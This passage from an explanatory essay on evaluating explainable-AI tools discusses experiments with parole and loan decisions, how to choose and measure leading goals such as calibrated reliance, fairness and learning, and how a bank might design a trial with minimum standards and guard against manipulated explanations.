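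The parole experiment's other positive result is doubtful too. On average, 45.3% of a participant's refusals were right with no AI, compared with 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with fairness explanations. But half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all refusals must have been right even without AI. The 45.3% average could be low because participants who refused nobody were scored as 0%, and refusing nobody would be more common with 8 decisions than with 32.

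We can't tell from the published gaps whether the true effect of fairness explanations is large, small or zero. Daish and colleagues could learn more from the data they already have by randomly drawing 8 balanced decisions from each of the longer conditions, recalculating the gaps, and repeating this many times. If the gaps were still smaller with fairness explanations, chance would no longer be a good explanation.

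### Testing whether decisions become fairer

There is reasonable evidence that explanations help people notice bias when the explanations openly show a model using race or sex, and good evidence that they can make a process seem more or less fair. There is much weaker evidence that they make people's decisions fairer. A bank could test this last claim with its own loan officers and old loans whose outcomes it knows.

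The bank would randomly assign officers to see the score alone, the score with an ordinary explanation, the score with the model's error rates for each group, or all three. Every officer should judge the same number of applications. Some officers should work with a model that uses sex directly, some with one that uses a proxy for it, and some with a fair model. Without the fair model, an officer who suspected every model of bias would seem very good at detecting bias.

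For each group of applicants, the bank should count separately how often officers correct the model's mistakes and how often they override its good advice. Otherwise, a shift in errors from women to men could look like better judgement. The bank should also record which group each gap between groups favours, then average the gaps across officers.

Such a test would need to be fairly large. If officers are right 60% of the time and each judges 16 men and 16 women, chance alone would give each officer's gap a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 100 officers in each of two conditions, the difference between the average gaps would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. If an explanation reduced the true gap by 5 points, the bank would have only about an even chance of detecting the reduction.

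## Choosing the leading goal for a setting and testing the others

Pluralists about explanation think that the leading goal should depend on the setting. If a bank found in a trial that a bar chart made its officers' decisions fairer but slower, whether it should use the chart would still depend on how much fairness and speed matter there.

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) argues that an explanation is a means to an end, so its quality depends on what it has to explain, to whom and why.

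*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) starts by sorting the people with an interest in a system into five classes. In lending, the loan officer is a user, the applicant is an affected party, the programmers are developers, the managers who choose the model are deployers, and the officials who make the rules are regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the same classes to plan how a medical decision support system could comply with the EU's AI Act.

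Langer and colleagues used more than 100 publications to list 29 things these people might want, such as usability for users and fairness for affected parties. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would help.

These wishes can conflict even within one class. A company may want to be open about how it selects staff but also to stop candidates from gaming its tests. In one study that Langer and colleagues describe, extra information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable.

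They also distinguish whether a system has a property from whether people can tell. A bank that names fairness as its goal therefore has to say whether it wants people to detect unfair decisions or wants the decisions to change.

### Which measures suit which use

Participants in the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar tried to match measures to uses, building on a survey reported in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investments how much twelve qualities of an explanation matter for different uses. On a five-point scale, fidelity was rated highest for audits at 4.66, and completeness scored 4.28. For decision support, showing how certain the AI is was rated highest at 4.31, and completeness scored only 3.34. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so they are a reason to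 measure a quality but not evidence that it helps.

Stumpf and colleagues report the seminar's view that when experts use explanations to improve a model, the main measures are performance and the quality of the explanations. End users' satisfaction matters less. An experiment should also include experts who correct the model without explanations, since their corrections might improve it anyway.

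For audits, the seminar set aside both reliance and the joint performance of people and AI. Its main measures are understanding, fidelity, stability, coverage of many cases, and the auditor's self-reported trust. Trust is a strange measure of success here because an auditor who finds that a model discriminates should trust it less, so a good explanation could lower the rating.

The seminar also planned studies for particular settings, including one on hiring, where an AI screens applicants for interviews. Applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs such as unions, and perhaps job-centre staff would look at different versions of the interface and judge how well the system does its job. Researchers would measure perceived fairness, satisfaction, trust and observed understanding, and calculate the explanations' fidelity, stability and coverage. These measures could show whether the explanations make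 sense to each group. To find out whether the explanations expose unfairness, researchers would also need to include some models with a known bias.

In the intensive-care case, a nurse has to choose which patient gets the one free bed. She would choose alone, then choose again after seeing the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. Some nurses would see only the ranking, and others would also see one of two kinds of explanation. The AI would be right in 80% of cases, and the researchers would report the results separately for the cases where it was wrong. The main measures are whether the nurse picks the right patient and whether she follows the advice when she should. Testing her understanding is optional here, although understanding is among the most important measures for an audit.

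Few researchers choose their measures this way. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that most papers still focus on understanding, trust and performance, and that existing frameworks rarely specify what to measure in each setting.

### Five questions about the setting

"Decision support" covers both a nurse with one free bed and an officer with a day's loan files, so the type of use isn't enough to rank the goals. People can want different things even from the same prediction. Jin and colleagues give the example of a house seller who wants to learn how to raise the price an AI has estimated, and an estate agent who wants to know why the estimate differs from her own. Five questions can narrow the choice:

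- Who bears the cost of an error? If it falls on someone other than the person deciding, that person may have little reason to look for bad advice, which favours calibrated reliance. If it falls on thousands of people whom no single decision-maker sees, somebody has to study the model itself, which favours understanding.
- Can the person check the advice in time? If so, an explanation that makes checking quicker can improve reliance. If not, a confidence score or training beforehand may help more.
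- Will the person also have to work without the system? The more often this happens, and the more harm a mistake would then do, the stronger the case for learning.
- Does the institution owe anyone reasons? If it does, it needs an accurate and readable explanation for that person, whether or not the explanation improves decisions.
- How many cases does the person handle in an hour? Someone with two may have time for a detailed explanation. Someone with thirty will probably ignore it, so usability limits what any explanation can achieve.

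In emergency triage, an error can harm the patient, and the nurse has only minutes. She can check a few vital signs but can't work through a long report. Calibrated reliance should be the leading goal, with a strict limit on how long the explanation takes to read. But a hospital whose system often goes down could reasonably put learning first, because its nurses will have to rank patients without the system.

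Once a bank has refused a loan, improving how the loan officer relies on the AI is too late to help that applicant. She bears the consequences, the bank owes her reasons, and she has days or weeks to check them. Fairness should therefore be the leading goal, particularly her ability to contest the decision. Someone who agrees with Edwards and Veale that outside audits protect people better than letters of explanation might spend more on audits and less on the letters, but the letters would still have to be true.

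A hiring auditor has weeks to examine a model that may affect thousands of applicants, and never has to follow its advice. Understanding should be the leading goal, and the explanations need high fidelity, because understanding a false explanation doesn't help the auditor. A critic could reasonably put outcomes first instead, since comparing how often the model passes equally qualified men and women requires no explanation. Explanations would then mainly help the auditor find the cause of a gap.

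Learning should be the leading goal for a trainee who practises on old cases, because her mistakes can't harm anyone, she has time to check the advice, and she will eventually have to work without it. A design that slows her down or lowers her score that day may therefore still be good. If she will always have the system at work, her employer might prefer to teach her to recognise when it is wrong, which would make calibrated reliance the leading goal.

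Whichever goal leads, the others still need measuring, and each can appear to succeed when it hasn't.

| Goal | Question asked | Self-report measure | Observed measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the person predict what the model will do, and say why? | Agreement with "I understand how the model works" | Predictions of the model's output for new or altered cases | Assuming that people who feel they understand really do |
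| Calibrated trust | Does the person follow right advice and reject wrong advice? | Trust questionnaire | How often people switch to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong | Counting more trust or more agreement as success |
| Usability | Can the person use the explanation in the time available? | Ratings of satisfaction, ease of use and workload | Time per case and continued use | Choosing the design people like best without testing their decisions |
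| Fairness | Can people detect and contest unfair treatment, and do decisions become fairer? | Ratings of perceived fairness | Planted faults that people find, and error rates for each group | Assuming that a process is fair because it seems fair |
| Learning | Does the person get better at the task without the system? | Ratings of one's own competence | Accuracy on new cases, later and without the system | Testing people while they still have the system's help |

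### An evaluation plan for the loan tool

Suppose the bank is considering the bar chart for its officers' screens. Calibrated reliance is a sensible leading goal for this screen because applicants suffer much of the harm from a bad score, officers can check some of the facts behind it, and refused applicants get their reasons in a separate letter.

The bank randomly assigns officers to work without the model, with the score alone, or with the score and the chart. Without the score-only group, the bank might credit the chart with a benefit that came from the score. In the first week, every officer judges 100 old loans with known outcomes. Officers who have access to the model judge each loan twice, once before seeing its advice and once after.

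The bank then needs a primary outcome, the one result that will decide whether the chart has succeeded. Final accuracy would be a poor choice, since a chart that simply made officers defer to a good model would raise it. The bank can instead average the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined:

(relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance) ÷ 2

Suppose an officer switches to the model's answer in the same share s of disagreements whether the model is right or wrong. Her ratios are s and 1 − s, which always average 0.5. To score higher, she has to tell right advice from wrong. Of the three officers compared earlier, A scores about 0.58, B 0.70 and C 0.85.

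If officers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, a trial with 100 officers in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.58 to 0.63.

Before the trial starts, the bank also sets a floor, or minimum acceptable level, for each of the other goals. It might accept the chart only if:

- officers' final decisions are at most 2 percentage points less accurate than with the score alone;
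- officers can predict whether the model will put a new applicant above the 25% limit in at least 70% of cases, when half of the cases are above it;
- each file takes at most 30 seconds longer, which adds 20 minutes to a day of forty files;
- the gap between men and women in how often officers refuse people who would repay is at most 3 points wider than with the score alone;
- after six months, officers who have used the chart are at most 3 points less accurate without the model than colleagues who never had it.

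These numbers are only examples, and a bank would have to defend its own.

A result meets a floor only if it rules out values below that floor. Suppose accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 1. The fall isn't statistically significant, but it could be larger than the 2 points the bank allows, so the chart hasn't met the floor.

Floors can therefore require a larger trial than the primary outcome does. Suppose each officer judges 30 men and 30 women who repaid, and refuses about 30% of them. Even if the chart leaves the gap in refusal rates between men and women unchanged, the bank would need about 240 officers in each trial group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap has not widened by 3 points. A smaller bank could give each officer more applications or run the trial with other banks, but it shouldn't relax the floor after seeing the results.

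The officers then work in their assigned groups for six months, because a test in the first week would miss a slow loss of skill. At the end, all three groups judge a new set of past loans without the score or the chart. If officers who had only the score do as badly as those who also had the chart, the model is more likely than the chart to have caused the loss of skill.

If the chart improves the primary outcome and meets every floor, the bank adopts it. If it improves reliance but takes too long, the bank can shorten it and retest it. If the primary outcome doesn't improve, officers get the score alone, even if they liked the chart.

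### Floors or a weighted sum?

Instead of setting floors, the bank could give each design a score s for every goal and a weight w for how much that goal matters, then choose the design with the highest total:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Liao and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of this kind, with their survey ratings as a guide to the weights. But in a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. In their survey, fidelity scored 4.66 for audits, and novelty, meaning new or surprising information, scored 2.73. If an auditor used these ratings directly as weights, a gain of about 17 points for novelty could offset a loss of 10 points for fidelity. That would be a bad exchange, because surprising information doesn't help an auditor if it is false.

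Floors prevent such exchanges, but a design that narrowly misses one fails completely. A chart that lowered accuracy by 2.1 points would fail even if it greatly improved reliance, while one that lowered accuracy by 1.9 points could pass with a much smaller benefit. Designs also get no credit for exceeding the minimum.

A weighted sum works well when the benefit and the drawback fall on the same person. An officer, for example, might be willing to spend a few more seconds on a file to avoid some frustration. Floors are better for what the bank owes to other people, because saving the officer time doesn't make up for giving an applicant a false reason. The bank can combine the methods by rejecting every design that misses a floor and then using weights to choose among the rest.

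Both methods depend on value judgements, but floors make those judgements easier to challenge. For example, an applicants' group can argue about a 3-point gap more easily than about a weight of 0.2.

### When separate explanations remove the conflict

Some conflicts between goals disappear when different people can get different explanations. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends quick visual or interactive formats for people who work with a system, and plain language or counterfactuals for decision subjects. The bank could show the officer a short bar chart, send the applicant a letter and give the auditor access to the whole model, so the extra detail for the auditor would not slow the officer down.

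This solution doesn't work as well when one person has both goals, such as an officer who needs to work quickly and also to learn. The bank can give her brief explanations on live files and longer ones in practice sessions, but both take time from the same working day.

An applicant who wants both advice and grounds for a challenge needs two kinds of counterfactual, as Freiesleben and König also argue in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). The bank could put both in one letter if the letter stayed short enough to read.

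Separate explanations also do not remove conflicts of interest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, with a refused loan. A bank has no incentive to give an applicant grounds for a complaint, so a letter written for her may serve the bank's interests more than hers.

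A bank that wanted to fairwash its decisions could choose from many explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) reports the results of ten counterfactual algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. One changed only the applicant's bank account entry, another changed only the entry for other investments, and another changed all 14 facts, including sex.

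Someone outside the bank's control therefore has to check the letters. An auditor could make the bank commit to one method in advance, then compare its letters with the officers' screens and with the model's behaviour. Bordt and colleagues doubt that explanations added to a black box can ever do this job, and would rather have auditors test the model's decisions directly. They argue that if society wants to leave the bank no discretion, it must forbid the black box and favour interpretable models.

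### Who should choose the goal?

Accepting several goals for explanations is risky because a developer whose explanation fails to improve decisions can claim that its purpose was always user satisfaction. Suppose a developer tests an explanation that has no effect against five goals, with a 5% chance of a false success on each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

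*X Hacking* (2024) describes a similar trick, in which someone searches many accurate models for one whose explanations support a conclusion they have already chosen. Software that selects models automatically makes this easy to do, even by accident.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) raises the related problem that if a good explanation is whatever serves the user's goals, even a deceptive one could be good. A pluralist can rule this out by requiring a minimum level of fidelity in every setting.

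People who judge explanations only by whether they improve decisions avoid the first danger because they use a single standard. Pluralists can get much of the same discipline by requiring developers to commit to a primary outcome, and minimum levels for the others, before they see any results. The five questions also help because outsiders can check the answers. For example, a developer can't plausibly call a tool a training aid if officers use it only to process forty live files a day.

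A developer who commits to a goal in advance can't change it later but can still choose an easy one at the start, so it matters who chooses. The bank knows its officers' workload and can reasonably choose the leading goal for their screens. It shouldn't set the minimum standards that protect applicants on its own, because applicants are harmed if those standards are too low.

The law sets some of these floors. Langer and colleagues also use law and ethics to judge which of people's wishes are justified. Some are not, such as a driver's wish for a self-driving car that always saves its driver, whatever happens to anyone else. But legal floors can change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act mostly postponed its requirements. A bank that had promised applicants only what the law required could have delayed keeping those promises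 too.

Experts can't simply choose the leading goal for everyone else. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts and end users broadly agreed about which qualities matter for which use, but experts cared less than end users did about tailoring explanations to the reader. Experts rated tailoring at 3.63 for finding out what a system can do, while end users rated it at 4.28. The survey also left out contesting a decision, which might be the use that matters most to a refused applicant.

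A bank could ask a group of officers, auditors and borrowers' representatives to propose the floors. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends letting people explore alternative goals freely, for instance through simulations, but requiring an authorised decision before a new goal changes how a system operates. Before anyone approved a stricter fairness floor, the group could estimate how much longer each file would take under it. If officers later complained that the chart was too slow, the bank would have to reopen the decision and record its reasons rather than quietly putting speed first.
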